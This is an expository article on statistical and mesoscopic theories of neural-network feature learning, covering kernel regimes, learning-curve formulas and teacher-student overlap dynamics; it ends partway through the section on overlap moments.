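# Statistical and mesoscopic theories of feature learning in neural networks

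## Weights, intermediate quantities and test error

Statistical and mesoscopic theories of feature learning describe mathematically what changes inside a neural network as it learns. A neural network computes an output from an input using many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets the weights from examples. Hidden neurons are simple units between the input and the output, each of which computes some function of the input. A feature is a function computed by one hidden neuron or by a combination of several. In an image classifier, one feature might respond to vertical edges and another to fur.

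The weights describe a trained network completely, but even a small network with 1,000 hidden neurons and input images of 28 by 28 pixels has 785,000 of them. The test error, which measures how wrong the network is on inputs outside its training set, is a single number, and two networks can have the same test error while having learned quite different features. A mesoscopic description uses aggregate quantities that are coarser than the individual weights and finer than loss or accuracy. Physicists describe gases and magnets this way, and Elizabeth Gardner brought the approach to the study of learning when she worked out the memory capacity of the perceptron, an early single-neuron network.

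*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient in a network, and knows the exact rule by which it learns. A theory of deep learning is still hard to build because architecture, data, task and learning rule interact nonlinearly and in very many dimensions. Simon, Kunin and colleagues want a theory "at the right level of resolution", one that gives up detail for insight. This is a research programme more than a result, and the theories in this field differ in which quantities they place at that level.

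### A two-layer network in symbols

Take an input x made of d numbers. A two-layer network with N hidden neurons computes

hᵢ(x) = (1/√d) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ

f(x) = (1/√N) Σᵢ aᵢ σ(hᵢ(x))

The first line gives the pre-activation of neuron i, a weighted sum of the inputs. Row i of the matrix W holds that neuron's incoming weights, wᵢ. A fixed nonlinear activation function σ turns the pre-activation into the neuron's activation, and the readout weights aᵢ combine the N activations into the output f(x), where N is the width of the network. If all the weights start as independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one, the factors 1/√d and 1/√N keep both sums of order one, however large d and N become.

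In a deeper network, each hidden layer after the first takes the activations of the layer below as its input, so that h⁽ˡ⁾ = W⁽ˡ⁾σ(h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)/√N, and the readout acts on the last hidden layer.

The training set consists of P inputs xₚ with their labels yₚ. Training lowers the loss,

L = ½ Σₚ (f(xₚ) − yₚ)²,

while the test error is the average of (f(x) − y(x))² over fresh inputs from the same distribution. That last condition matters. Most of the theory has nothing to say about inputs of a kind that the network never met in training.

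### What counts as feature learning

Researchers have no agreed definition of feature learning. Ringel, Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning*, call it "a loosely defined term" for changes in a network's internal representations. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, recall an older and more concrete meaning, in which neurons become selective to task-relevant patterns in the input. A definition broad enough to cover most of the literature is a task-dependent change in the hidden-layer representation caused by training. Requiring task dependence excludes the effect of weight decay, a penalty that shrinks all the weights and so alters the hidden activations whatever the labels are.

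Stricter definitions require individual neurons to align with individual features of the target function. Whether a network has learned any features can therefore depend on the definition. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, analyse networks trained on labels from a second, fixed network. Early in training, the learning network learns the linear and quadratic parts of the target, although none of its neurons yet resembles any particular neuron of the fixed network. This counts as feature learning only under the broad definition.

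There is little doubt that real networks learn features, and Ringel and colleagues regard transfer learning as perhaps the most convincing evidence. Engineers take several trained layers from one network, add new layers on top, and train only the new ones on a related task. This works, so the old layers must have computed something useful beyond their original task.

### Two settings of training

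Gradient descent moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss L. Theorists usually study the limit of very small steps, gradient flow, in which each weight θ obeys dθ/dt = −∂L/∂θ.

The second setting adds noise:

dθ/dt = −∂L/∂θ + √(2T) ξ(t)

Here ξ is random noise, independent for each weight and each moment, and T is a temperature that sets its strength. Physicists call this Langevin dynamics. The weights never come to rest, but after a long time the probability of finding them at any given values stops changing. With a weight-decay penalty of Tθ²/2 per weight added to the loss, that final distribution is

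p(θ) ∝ exp(−Σθ²/2) · exp(−L/T).

This distribution is the Gibbs posterior. The first factor is the prior, the distribution of the weights before any data, and the second favours weights that fit the labels, more strictly at low temperature T. Bayes' rule gives the same formula if one assumes that the labels carry Gaussian noise of variance T, so theorists call these networks Bayesian even when they sample the weights by noisy gradient descent.

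The Gibbs posterior describes an ensemble of trained networks rather than any single one, and using it doesn't require following the history of training. It therefore cannot describe curriculum learning, where the order of the examples matters, as Helias and colleagues note. A real network may also never reach equilibrium. Ringel and colleagues answer that the loss and other aggregate quantities relax on similar timescales, and that equilibrium formulas have matched networks after a reasonable number of passes through the data. However, those networks were trained on the full dataset at low learning rates, unlike in ordinary practice. Checking equilibrium also takes a lot of computation. Helias and colleagues ran a million steps for a linear network with 100 hidden neurons and 80 training examples.

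### The kernel, and why it can freeze

A kernel gives the similarity of two inputs as the network represents them. For the hidden layer it is the average product of activations,

K(x, x′) = (1/N) Σᵢ σ(hᵢ(x)) σ(hᵢ(x′)).

Before training one can compute it exactly in a very wide network. For random Gaussian weights, the pair hᵢ(x), hᵢ(x′) is Gaussian with covariance C(x, x′) = x·x′/d, and different neurons are independent draws of this pair. K averages over N such draws, so by the law of large numbers it settles on one value as N grows. When σ is the error function, an S-shaped curve, that value is

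K₀(x, x′) = (2/π) arcsin[ 2C(x, x′) / √((1 + 2C(x, x))(1 + 2C(x′, x′))) ].

For inputs of squared length d, the kernel of an input with itself is about 0.46. The kernel is 0.22 for two inputs at an angle of 60 degrees and zero for two at right angles. For a deeper network, one substitutes K₀ back into the formula in place of C, once for each layer. The output f is a sum of many independent terms, so its values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian with covariance K₀. A random function with this property is called a Gaussian process, and K₀ is the network's Gaussian-process kernel.

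The kernel K₀ does not depend on the labels because the network is untrained. In an infinitely wide network with the factor 1/√N in front of the readout, the kernel stays the same even after training.

For Bayesian networks the reason is a contest between two terms. Write K for the P × P table of kernel values on the training inputs and y for the list of labels. In the account of Helias and colleagues, the posterior probability of a table K is

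p(K | y) ∝ exp[ −N γ(K) − ½ yᵀ(K + T·I)⁻¹y − ½ ln det(K + T·I) ].

The function γ measures how improbable it is that random neurons would produce the table K. It is zero at K₀ and positive elsewhere, and the factor N appears because all N neurons would have to deviate together. The other two terms contain the effect of the data and are of order P. If N goes to infinity while P stays fixed, the first term dominates, and the data shift the most probable K by an amount that falls as 1/N. In this limit the inner part of the network is, in their word, "stiff", and only the readout weights learn.

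Under gradient flow a different kernel does the work. The chain rule turns the motion of the weights into a motion of the outputs:

df(x)/dt = −Σₚ Θ(x, xₚ) (f(xₚ) − yₚ)

Θ(x, x′) = Σ_θ (∂f(x)/∂θ)(∂f(x′)/∂θ)

The neural tangent kernel Θ determines how much an error on one training example changes the output at every other input. For the two-layer network, it equals K plus a second term, (x·x′/d)(1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ² σ′(hᵢ(x)) σ′(hᵢ(x′)), which comes from changes in the hidden weights.

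The hidden weights therefore move and help to fit the labels, even though Θ stays constant. Suppose N is 10,000, so that 1/√N is 0.01, and each pre-activation shifts by about 0.01 in the direction that helps. The output then changes by about 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 (the number of neurons times the shift times the 1/√N prefactor), which is enough to fit a label of order one. The kernels hardly change because they are averages over neurons that have each changed by only about 1%. At larger N the shifts are smaller still. Ringel and colleagues give this argument as a heuristic, and Jacot and colleagues gave the proof in 2018.

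In the lazy regime, the kernel stays at its initial value throughout training. Because the kernel is fixed, there is an explicit formula for the trained network and its test error. The network does not learn features in the broad sense, although the tangent kernel accounts for small movements in the hidden weights, which the Gaussian-process kernel does not.

For fully connected networks on standard image sets, the agreement between the Gaussian process and the trained network tends to improve with width, as the limit predicts. For convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across an image, Ringel and colleagues report that the Gaussian process does worse than the finite network by around 5%, depending on one detail of the architecture. They add that no one has carefully made this comparison for any other competitive models. A 5% gap in one family of networks is modest evidence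 against the lazy regime. The stronger argument is that it cannot explain transfer learning at all.

The freezing depends on the output prefactor, which is 1/√N in standard scaling and 1/N in mean-field scaling. With 10,000 neurons, mean-field scaling makes the output change by 10,000 times the typical neuron's shift times 1/10,000, so an output change of order one needs a shift of order one in the typical neuron. The pre-activations reorganise and the kernel changes with them, even as N goes to infinity. Gradient descent then needs a learning rate that grows in proportion to N, because the gradients are smaller. A Bayesian network needs a temperature that falls as 1/N, or the noise would overwhelm the labels. In the limit, the network is described by the distribution of neurons over possible weight vectors, which has its own equation of motion. An infinitely wide network can therefore be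 lazy or learn features, depending on whether the output is divided by the extra factor of √N.

### Three large-size limits

Aggregates become predictable only when something is large, and the theories differ in what they let grow.

In the infinite-width limit, the width N goes to infinity while d and P stay fixed. Real networks are seldom close to this limit. Ringel and colleagues put typical widths at about a thousand for fully connected networks and a hundred for convolutional ones, far below the size of most training sets. They also find the corrections to the Gaussian process grow with the amount of data divided by the width, so the limit is a poor match even for a wide network trained on many more examples than it has neurons.

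In the proportional limit, N and P grow together with P/N fixed. All terms in the formula for p(K | y) are then of order N, so neither the prior nor the data can dominate, and the labels can alter the kernel even under standard scaling. Two families of theory differ on whether the labels change only the kernel's overall size or also its shape.

The extensive-width limit lets N and d grow together with N/d fixed. Earlier work on learning from a fixed target network mostly assumed only a few hidden neurons. In this limit, the target can have as many features as the network has neurons, which Zhou and colleagues consider closer to practice. However, the similarities between the neurons of the two networks form a table with N² entries, which grows without bound.

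A network with N = 1,000 hidden neurons, trained on P = 60,000 images of d = 28 × 28 pixels, has P/N = 60 and N/d ≈ 1.3. The infinite-width limit at fixed P looks like a bad choice for it, but finding out which of the other limits will describe it well takes an experiment, because the two ratios alone are not enough to tell.

### Order parameters and self-consistency

An order parameter is an aggregate quantity that stays predictable when the system is large and can serve as a variable in the theory. A simple model of a magnet shows how a single number can be an order parameter.

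Let there be n units, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1), and let m be their average. Every unit tends to agree with all the others, with a coupling of strength J, so that the energy is −nJm²/2. Heat, at temperature T, works against agreement. Any one unit feels only the combined pull of the rest, which is Jm, and a unit under a pull of that size has an average value of tanh(Jm/T). But the units are all alike, so this average must be m again:

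m = tanh(Jm/T)

This is a self-consistency equation: m creates the pull, and the pull must reproduce m.

The curve tanh(Jm/T) has slope J/T at the origin and then flattens. If T is above J, this slope is less than one, so the curve stays below the straight line m for every positive m. The only solution is then m = 0, where as many units point up as down. If T is below J, the curve starts out steeper than the line and crosses it again once on each side of the origin, which adds a positive and a negative solution. These lie at about ±0.53 when T = 0.9J and at about ±0.96 when T = 0.5J, where 98% of the units point the same way.

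Zero still solves the equation below T = J, but it is no longer a probable value of the average m. The probability of m scales as exp{n[Jm²/(2T) + H(m)]}, where nH(m) is the logarithm of the number of arrangements with that average. Near m = 0 the bracket is approximately a constant plus ½(J/T − 1)m², so zero is a peak of the probability above T = J and a trough below it. Because n multiplies the whole bracket, a value of m with even a slightly larger bracket is overwhelmingly more probable in a large system. The exponent N γ(K) in the Bayesian network works the same way.

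Knowing m is nearly enough to describe a large magnet. Its n units have 2ⁿ possible arrangements, but each unit behaves almost as if it were independent of the others, pointing up with probability (1 + m)/2. The same method applied to a network replaces a sum over many neurons that fluctuates little by its mean, works out the simpler theory that results, and requires that theory to give the same mean. The order parameter may then be a whole kernel or a table of overlaps, and its equation may have no closed-form solution. Ringel and colleagues warn against theories whose equations take more computation to solve numerically than training the network does.

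### Closure, sufficiency and structure

A mesoscopic description can succeed or fail in three separate respects. It has closure if the chosen quantities determine their own values, or their own evolution during training, without reference to the individual weights. It has sufficiency if these quantities determine the test error. It has structure if one can tell from them what the network has learned internally.

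The magnet's magnetization m has closure, because it obeys a self-consistency equation, and it determines the energy, which corresponds to the test error. The frozen kernel of the lazy regime has closure trivially, since it never changes, and together with the training labels it is sufficient to determine the test error. But it lacks structure, because it is the same kernel whether the labels separate cats from dogs or are pure noise. The test error itself is sufficient by definition but has neither closure nor structure.

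Closure can also be lost during a single training run. In the extensive-width networks studied by Zhou and colleagues, the current values of two order parameters are enough to predict their later values and the test error, as long as the trained network is learning only the linear and quadratic parts of its target. Once individual neurons begin to align with individual neurons of the target network, the equations for the two order parameters no longer hold. Zhou and colleagues can estimate when this happens, but they found no small closed set of quantities that describes training afterwards.

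## How a kernel determines test error

If the kernel stays fixed, training a network amounts to kernel ridge regression, an older statistical method whose test error one can calculate. Write K again for the P × P table of kernel values on the training inputs and y for the list of labels. The prediction at a new input x is

f(x) = Σₚ K(x, xₚ) αₚ, with α = (K + δ·I)⁻¹ y.

The ridge δ controls how far the fit can deviate from the labels. The average output of a lazy Bayesian network at temperature T is this f with δ = T. If a lazy network's output starts at zero, the same formula gives its output at the end of gradient flow, with δ = 0 and the tangent kernel Θ in place of K.

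The formula requires the actual training set. The theory of learning curves uses only the kernel, the distribution of inputs and the target to predict the test error for a typical training set of P examples.

### Modes, threshold and learned fractions

An eigenfunction φᵢ of the kernel is a function that comes back merely rescaled when one averages it against the kernel:

average over x′ of K(x, x′) φᵢ(x′) = λᵢ φᵢ(x).

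The factor λᵢ is the eigenvalue of the eigenfunction φᵢ, and i numbers the eigenfunctions from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. The eigenfunctions, also called modes, are scaled so that φᵢ² averages to one over the inputs. The product of two different modes averages to zero. If the inputs are spread evenly around a circle and the kernel depends only on the angle between them, the modes are sines and cosines. Any target is a sum of modes, y(x) = Σᵢ vᵢ φᵢ(x), and vᵢ² is the target's power in mode i.

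Three equations then lead from the number of examples to the test error E:

P = Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + δ/κ

ℓᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ)

E = [P/(P − Σᵢ ℓᵢ²)] · [Σᵢ (1 − ℓᵢ)² vᵢ² + ε²]

The first equation fixes a threshold κ, which falls as P grows. In the second, ℓᵢ is the fraction of vᵢ that the regression recovers on average. A mode whose eigenvalue equals κ is half learned, and one whose eigenvalue is nine times κ is 90% learned. The third equation adds the power that the regression has not recovered to the variance ε² of any noise on the training and test labels. Its first bracket, which is never below one, accounts for the error that arises when the regression fits noise and unlearned modes with modes that it can learn.

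Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived this result in different notation with the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials for averaging over random training sets. Peter Sollich had found a version of it in 2001. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, derived it with little more than linear algebra. They call ℓᵢ the learnability of a mode and prove that with zero ridge the learnabilities add up to exactly P. Each new example therefore adds one unit of learnability, divided among the modes, and a kernel that does better on some functions must do worse on others. This conservation law is exact, but the formula for E is an approximation because its derivation treats the eigenfunctions' values at random inputs as independent Gaussian numbers.

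Suppose 800 modes share one eigenvalue, all other eigenvalues are zero, and there is no ridge. With P below 800, every mode has learnability P/800. If the target has total power one and there is no noise, E is 1 − P/800, so 400 examples halve the error. Label noise adds ε²/(1 − P/800). This term is 20 times the noise variance at 760 examples and diverges as P approaches 800, so near that point more data make the predictions worse. Canatar and colleagues show that a ridge equal to the noise variance removes this peak and gives the lowest error at every P, provided the kernel and the target are scaled to size one.

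Real kernels have unequal eigenvalues, and regression learns the modes with large eigenvalues from fewer examples, which is called spectral bias. While regression is learning one group of modes, the groups with smaller eigenvalues behave like an additional ridge, and the target's power in them behaves like label noise. For a mode with a very small eigenvalue, training on a few examples can give a larger error than training on none, because the regression attributes that mode's values to other modes.

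Spectral bias helps if the target has most of its power in the leading modes, a property that Canatar and colleagues call task-model alignment. They used the tangent kernel of a two-layer network to compare two tasks on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, telling 0s from 1s and telling 8s from 9s. The eigenvalues were almost the same for both tasks, but the error fell much faster on the first, whose target had more of its power in the first few modes.

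### How well the formula predicts

The predicted curves lay close to the measured ones, averaged over 50 trials, on both digit tasks. The predictions were also close for a Gaussian kernel on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. To test the eigenlearning equations, Simon and colleagues also trained real networks with four hidden layers of 500 neurons on two-class versions of both datasets, and again found good agreement. The predictions remained informative for networks as narrow as 50 neurons per layer on inputs of eight binary digits.

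These tests are more impressive as explanations than as forecasts, because Canatar and colleagues obtained λᵢ and vᵢ by diagonalising the kernel on the whole dataset, including the test images and their labels. Diagonalising the kernel also takes a lot of computation, which grows as the cube of the number of images.

Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, avoided the problem with an estimate that Craven and Wahba had proposed in 1978:

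E ≈ (mean squared training error) · [P / (δ · tr(K + δ·I)⁻¹)]²,

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Everything on the right comes from the training set, and Wei and colleagues show that the estimate agrees with the formula for E under a standard assumption about large random matrices. They tested it on tangent kernels from large image classifiers called residual networks, in five combinations of network and dataset. Across many training-set sizes and ridges, the correlation between predicted and actual error was between 0.979 and 0.999. More than 90% of the predictions were off by at most 0.09, in both relative and absolute terms.

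Estimates that leave out alignment did worse. One based on the eigenvalues alone, with two constants fitted to the measured errors, had correlations with the true error ranging from 0.080 to 0.977. Another used the size of the fitted weights, as many classical error bounds do, and its correlation was negative in all five cases. The eigenvalues therefore don't determine test error without the target's coefficients, but the two together very nearly do.

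E is an average over test inputs and training sets. The eigenlearning equations also show that, across training sets, learned coefficient i has mean ℓᵢvᵢ and variance Eℓᵢ²/P. One could use these to calculate the typical size of the error at a given input x. The equations don't give the error that one trained network makes on a particular image, and finding that requires running the regression. Canatar and colleagues note that with few examples, even the overall error varies noticeably from one training set to the next.

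### The cost of sparse parity

Let each input be a list of d = 30 numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the label be the product of four of them. This label, called a 4-bit parity, is hard to learn with the initial kernel of a fully connected network. That kernel is rotation-invariant, meaning it depends only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them.

For any such kernel, the eigenfunctions on these inputs are the products of subsets of the 30 numbers, and each eigenvalue depends only on the size of the subset. There are 30 modes of degree one, 435 of degree two, 4,060 of degree three and C(30,4) = 27,405 of degree four. The target is one of the degree-four modes, which all have the same eigenvalue and therefore the same learnability ℓ₄. By the conservation law, 27,405 · ℓ₄ cannot exceed P.

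Simon and colleagues also prove that the test error on a single mode is at least (1 − ℓ)². With 1,000 examples, ℓ₄ is at most 0.036, so the error is at least 0.93, compared with an error of one for always answering zero. With 10,000 examples, the error is still at least 0.40. Reducing it to 0.01 takes at least 24,665 examples, and more in practice, because modes of lower degree usually have larger eigenvalues and use up part of the total first. For the product of all the inputs in 31 dimensions, the eigenlearning bound requires nearly a billion examples to reach an error of 0.01.

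When d is large, there are roughly dᵏ/k! modes of degree k, which is why the literature gives the number of examples needed to learn them as dᵏ. Canatar and colleagues find the same power of d for inputs spread evenly over a sphere. Aguirre-López, Franz and Pastore (2025), in *Random features and polynomial rules*, simulated a network with 30-dimensional Gaussian inputs and a target with a linear and a quadratic part. They froze 10,000 random hidden neurons and trained only the readout. The error dropped once when P was of order d and again when P was of order d²/2. Width imposes a similar limit, because a network with frozen hidden neurons and a width of order dᵏ can fit polynomials only up to degree k, however many examples it gets.

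A fixed kernel needs about 27,000 examples on this task, and this is the baseline that feature learning has to beat. Far fewer examples contain enough information to solve the task. Someone who tried all 27,405 subsets in turn would almost always find the right one from 25 examples, since each label rules out about half of the wrong subsets. In *How feature learning breaks the curse of dimensionality in isotropic data*, Göring, Nam and colleagues attribute the gap between networks and their tangent-kernel limits to one mechanism: training makes the weights on the relevant inputs differ from the rest, which a kernel fixed in advance cannot do.

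### Kernels taken from trained networks

The derivation of the formula for E does not generally justify using a kernel measured from a trained network. It averages over training sets while holding the eigenfunctions fixed, but a trained network's kernel depends on the same labels that it would then be used to fit.

*On Kernel Regression with Data-Dependent Kernels* (Simon, 2022) works out the extreme case in which the kernel may be chosen after seeing the data. The best choice is the average of y(x)y(x′) over all targets consistent with the labels, and regression with this kernel gives the best possible predictions. The matrix of its values on the training set is yyᵀ, which has a single mode, perfectly aligned with the labels regardless of how good the predictions are on other inputs.

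Random labels show how badly the theory can then fail. With 1,000 examples labelled +1 or −1 at random and a ridge of one, inserting yyᵀ into the estimate that Wei and colleagues used gives a test error of about one millionth. The true error is one, because random labels can't be predicted. The effect is far weaker in trained networks, but Simon saw it in a small convolutional network trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images. Its tangent kernel became more aligned with the labels during training, and the increase was larger on the training images than on 8,000 new ones.

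One remedy is to fit the kernel to data other than the data that shaped it. Wei and colleagues did this for four of their five kernels. They took residual networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, gave them new random output layers, and used their tangent kernels on other image datasets. The kernels' error rates were fairly close to those of the same networks after further training on the new data (fine-tuning), and well below those of a linear fit to the last hidden layer.

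| Dataset | Fine-tuned network | Tangent kernel | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 6.7% | 14.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.9% | 19.0% | 33.9% |
| Flowers-102 | 5.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Food-101 | 15.3% | 21.3% | 33.7% |

The theory also helps to explain what training on ImageNet had changed. Wei and colleagues found that the kernel's eigenvalues fell off more slowly than at random initialisation, which by itself would raise the error, but the kernel was also better aligned with the target, which more than offset this. If the target's power in mode i falls as i^−(1+α), the error falls as P^−α with the best ridge and no label noise. On CIFAR-100, training raised the estimated α from 0.016 to 0.128 and the measured α from 0.014 to 0.124. Ten times as much data lowers the squared error by about 3% with the random kernel and by about 25% with the trained one.

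*Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets* (2020) also tests a kernel from the end of training by refitting it on examples that were not used to produce it. This kernel did better than the initial kernel and about as well as the network.

Other comparisons test only whether the trained kernel retains what the network learned. Philip Long named this kernel the "after kernel" in *Properties of the After Kernel* (2021). He found that for much of training, a standard classifier using it had a clearly lower test error than the network, though the network matched it by the end. In *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026), a network predicted the critical temperatures of materials with an error of 2.11 K. Regression with its trained kernel had an error of 2.24 K, compared with 21.7 K for the untrained kernel. The trained kernel evidently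 retains most of what the network learned. But such a close match doesn't test the learning-curve formula, which has to predict the error from the kernel's modes.

A trained network's kernel is limited by the amount of data the network was trained on, even when the kernel is fitted to separate data. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained convolutional networks to tell dogs from horses on between 1,000 and about a million synthetic images, then used each network's kernel to fit 500 images. The kernels kept improving as the networks' training sets grew. When they instead took the kernel from a network trained on a fixed number of images and gave more data only to the regression, its error fell as a smaller power of P than the error of a network trained on all the data. Predicting a network's learning curve therefore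 requires giving the formula a different kernel at each P.

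## Overlaps between neurons in teacher and student networks

It is easier to study how a hidden layer changes during training if one knows which features it should learn. Theorists therefore train one network, the student, on labels generated by a second, fixed network, the teacher. The teacher's hidden neurons are the features to learn, and one can compare the student's hidden neurons with them at any point in training.

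The comparison uses overlaps between weight vectors. Write wᵢ for the incoming weights of student neuron i and w*ⱼ for those of teacher neuron j. The overlaps form three tables:

Rᵢⱼ = wᵢ·w*ⱼ/d

Sᵢⱼ = wᵢ·wⱼ/d

Tᵢⱼ = w*ᵢ·w*ⱼ/d

R contains the overlaps between the student's neurons and the teacher's, S contains those among the student's neurons, and T contains those among the teacher's. Only R and S change during training. If all the weight vectors have squared length d, an overlap is the cosine of the angle between two of them.

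### Closed equations for a few hidden neurons

Saad and Solla showed in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (1995) that these tables are enough to describe the training of a narrow network. They fixed every readout weight at one, so that f(x) = Σᵢ σ(hᵢ(x)), and took σ(h) = erf(h/√2). The inputs are random, with independent components of mean zero and variance one. Training is online, so each gradient step uses a single new example.

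With learning rate η, a step changes wᵢ by (η/√d) δᵢ x, where δᵢ = σ′(hᵢ)(y − f). Taking the inner product with w*ⱼ and dividing by d gives the change in the overlap:

ΔRᵢⱼ = (η/d) δᵢ h*ⱼ

Here h*ⱼ is the pre-activation of teacher neuron j. The input x has d components, but the right-hand side depends on it only through the pre-activations of the two networks. For large d these are jointly Gaussian, and their covariances are the overlaps themselves. The average of hᵢh*ⱼ, for example, is Rᵢⱼ. The average change in an overlap is therefore a function of the overlaps alone. A single step changes an overlap by an amount of order 1/d, so a visible change takes about d steps, over which the randomness of individual examples averages out. If t is the number of examples divided by d, and ⟨ ⟩ is an average over inputs, then

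dRᵢⱼ/dt = η⟨δᵢ h*ⱼ⟩

dSᵢⱼ/dt = η⟨δᵢ hⱼ⟩ + η⟨δⱼ hᵢ⟩ + η²⟨δᵢ δⱼ⟩

These equations become exact as d goes to infinity. Saad and Solla's *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks* gives all the averages explicitly, so a computer can solve the equations without simulating a network.

The overlaps also fix the test error. Expanding (f − y)² produces products of two neurons' activations, and each product has an average of the form

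⟨σ(hᵢ)σ(h*ⱼ)⟩ = (2/π) arcsin[ Rᵢⱼ / √((1 + Sᵢᵢ)(1 + Tⱼⱼ)) ].

Apart from the scaling of σ, this is the same arcsine formula as for the frozen kernel of a wide network. For narrow networks, then, the overlaps have closure and sufficiency. They also have structure, because R shows which student neuron has aligned with which teacher neuron.

Saad and Solla solved the equations for three student neurons and three teacher neurons, with the teacher's weight vectors at right angles to one another. This case has nine student–teacher overlaps, the entries of R, and six distinct student–student overlaps, the entries of S. The error falls quickly at first, then stays almost constant on a long plateau. At a small learning rate, every entry of S on the plateau is 1/5 and every entry of R is 1/√15, or about 0.26. The three student neurons are then identical, and each points along the sum of the three teacher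 vectors. Their mean squared error is about 0.04, compared with 1 for always outputting zero, so they already approximate the teacher well.

The symmetric arrangement is unstable. If each student neuron is slightly closer to a different teacher neuron, that difference grows exponentially, by a factor of e every 22/η examples per input dimension, until each student neuron has aligned with its own teacher neuron. This stage is called specialisation. The length of the plateau depends on the logarithm of the initial difference, as *Supervised Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2020) also notes, so an initial difference a thousand times smaller adds only about 150/η examples per input dimension. After specialisation, the error decays exponentially to zero if the learning rate is below about 5.4 divided by the number of hidden neurons. A student with fewer neurons than the teacher keeps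 a residual error roughly proportional to the number of neurons it lacks.

*Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (2019) applies the same method to ReLU networks, whose activation function is max(h, 0), and to students with more neurons than the teacher.

### Hermite coefficients and the information exponent

How fast a student neuron finds a teacher neuron depends on the shape of the activation function. For Gaussian inputs the natural way to describe that shape is to split σ into Hermite polynomials:

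σ(z) = Σₖ (μₖ/k!) Heₖ(z), with μₖ = ⟨σ(z)Heₖ(z)⟩ for a standard Gaussian z.

The first few are He₁ = z, He₂ = z² − 1 and He₃ = z³ − 3z. The numbers μₖ are the Hermite coefficients of σ, and the component of degree k contributes μₖ²/k! to the average of σ². For ReLU, the linear component accounts for 73% of the variance and the quadratic component for 23%. There is no cubic component, and the components of degree four and above together account for just over 3%.

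If two pre-activations u and v have variance one and covariance c, then Heₖ(u)Heₖ(v) averages to k!·cᵏ, while products of different degrees average to zero. The component of degree k therefore depends on an overlap only through its kth power. An overlap of 0.05 gives a signal of 0.05 in the linear component but only 0.000125 in the cubic one.

When one student neuron learns from one teacher neuron, their overlap ω starts at about 1/√d, as is typical of random vectors in d dimensions, and grows at a rate proportional to ωᵏ⁻¹. Here k is the information exponent, which Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2021) defined as the lowest degree, at least one, at which the activation function has a nonzero Hermite coefficient. The growth rate is constant when k is one, and growth is exponential when k is two. When k is three or more, growth is so slow at the start that the student spends most of its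 training close to where it began. Online gradient descent needs about d examples when k is one or two, and dᵏ⁻¹ when k is larger, up to logarithmic factors. If d is 1,000, that is roughly a million examples for an exponent of three and a billion for an exponent of four.

A target with several relevant directions can be easier to learn than its highest degree suggests. If the target is z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, the student can learn z₁ from the linear term. Knowing z₁ helps it learn z₂ from the second term, and knowing both helps it learn z₃ from the third. Abbe and colleagues call such a target a staircase and measure its difficulty by its leap, the largest increase in degree from one term to the next. The product z₁z₂z₃ alone has a leap of three because it has no lower-degree terms.

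### Overlap moments in a wide network

For networks with a few hidden neurons, the Saad–Solla equations track only a handful of overlaps. When the student and teacher each have 1,000 hidden neurons and 784 inputs, R and S together contain about 1.5 million distinct overlaps, compared with 784,000 weights in the student's hidden layer. The equations still apply in principle, but they no longer reduce the number of variables.

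Zhou and colleagues replace the individual overlaps by statistics of their distribution. Their student and teacher both have width N and fixed readout weights of one, with the output divided by √N, and N and d grow together. Training is again online with Gaussian inputs. After each step they rescale the student's weight matrix so that the average squared length of its neurons' weight vectors stays at d. The moments of the overlaps are

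R⁽ᵏ⁾ = (1/N) Σᵢⱼ (Rᵢⱼ)ᵏ

and likewise S⁽ᵏ⁾ and T⁽ᵏ⁾. The kth power appears because of the averaging rule for Hermite polynomials, and for weight vectors of squared length d the test error splits exactly into one term per degree:

E = Σₖ (μₖ²/k!) [ T⁽ᵏ⁾ − 2R⁽ᵏ⁾ + S⁽ᵏ⁾ ].

The bracket for k = 1 is the squared distance between the sum of the student's weight vectors and the sum of the teacher's, divided by Nd. For k = 2 it is the squared distance between the matrices WᵀW and W*ᵀW*, divided by Nd². These matrices are the networks' weight covariances, and they show which input directions a layer's neurons jointly weight. The sum over k has infinitely many terms, so the moments are sufficient, but it is not obvious that any small set of them is closed.

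For a student with random weights, each bracket is close to 2. A ReLU student therefore starts with an error of about 0.68, of which 0.50 comes from the linear part of the target, 0.16 from the quadratic part and 0.02 from everything else.

### Learning the linear and quadratic parts

The first moments change first. For large N and d, they obey

R⁽¹⁾(t+1) = R⁽¹⁾(t) + (2ημ₁²/d)(T⁽¹⁾ − R⁽¹⁾)

S⁽¹⁾(t+1) = S⁽¹⁾(t) + (4ημ₁²/d)(R⁽¹⁾ − S⁽¹⁾)

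where t now counts single examples. The teacher pulls R⁽¹⁾ towards T⁽¹⁾, and S⁽¹⁾ follows. The remaining gap T⁽¹⁾ − R⁽¹⁾ shrinks by a factor of e every d/(2ημ₁²) examples, which for ReLU is 2d/η. These equations close without any assumption about the distribution of the overlaps, because all the other terms are too small to matter on this timescale.

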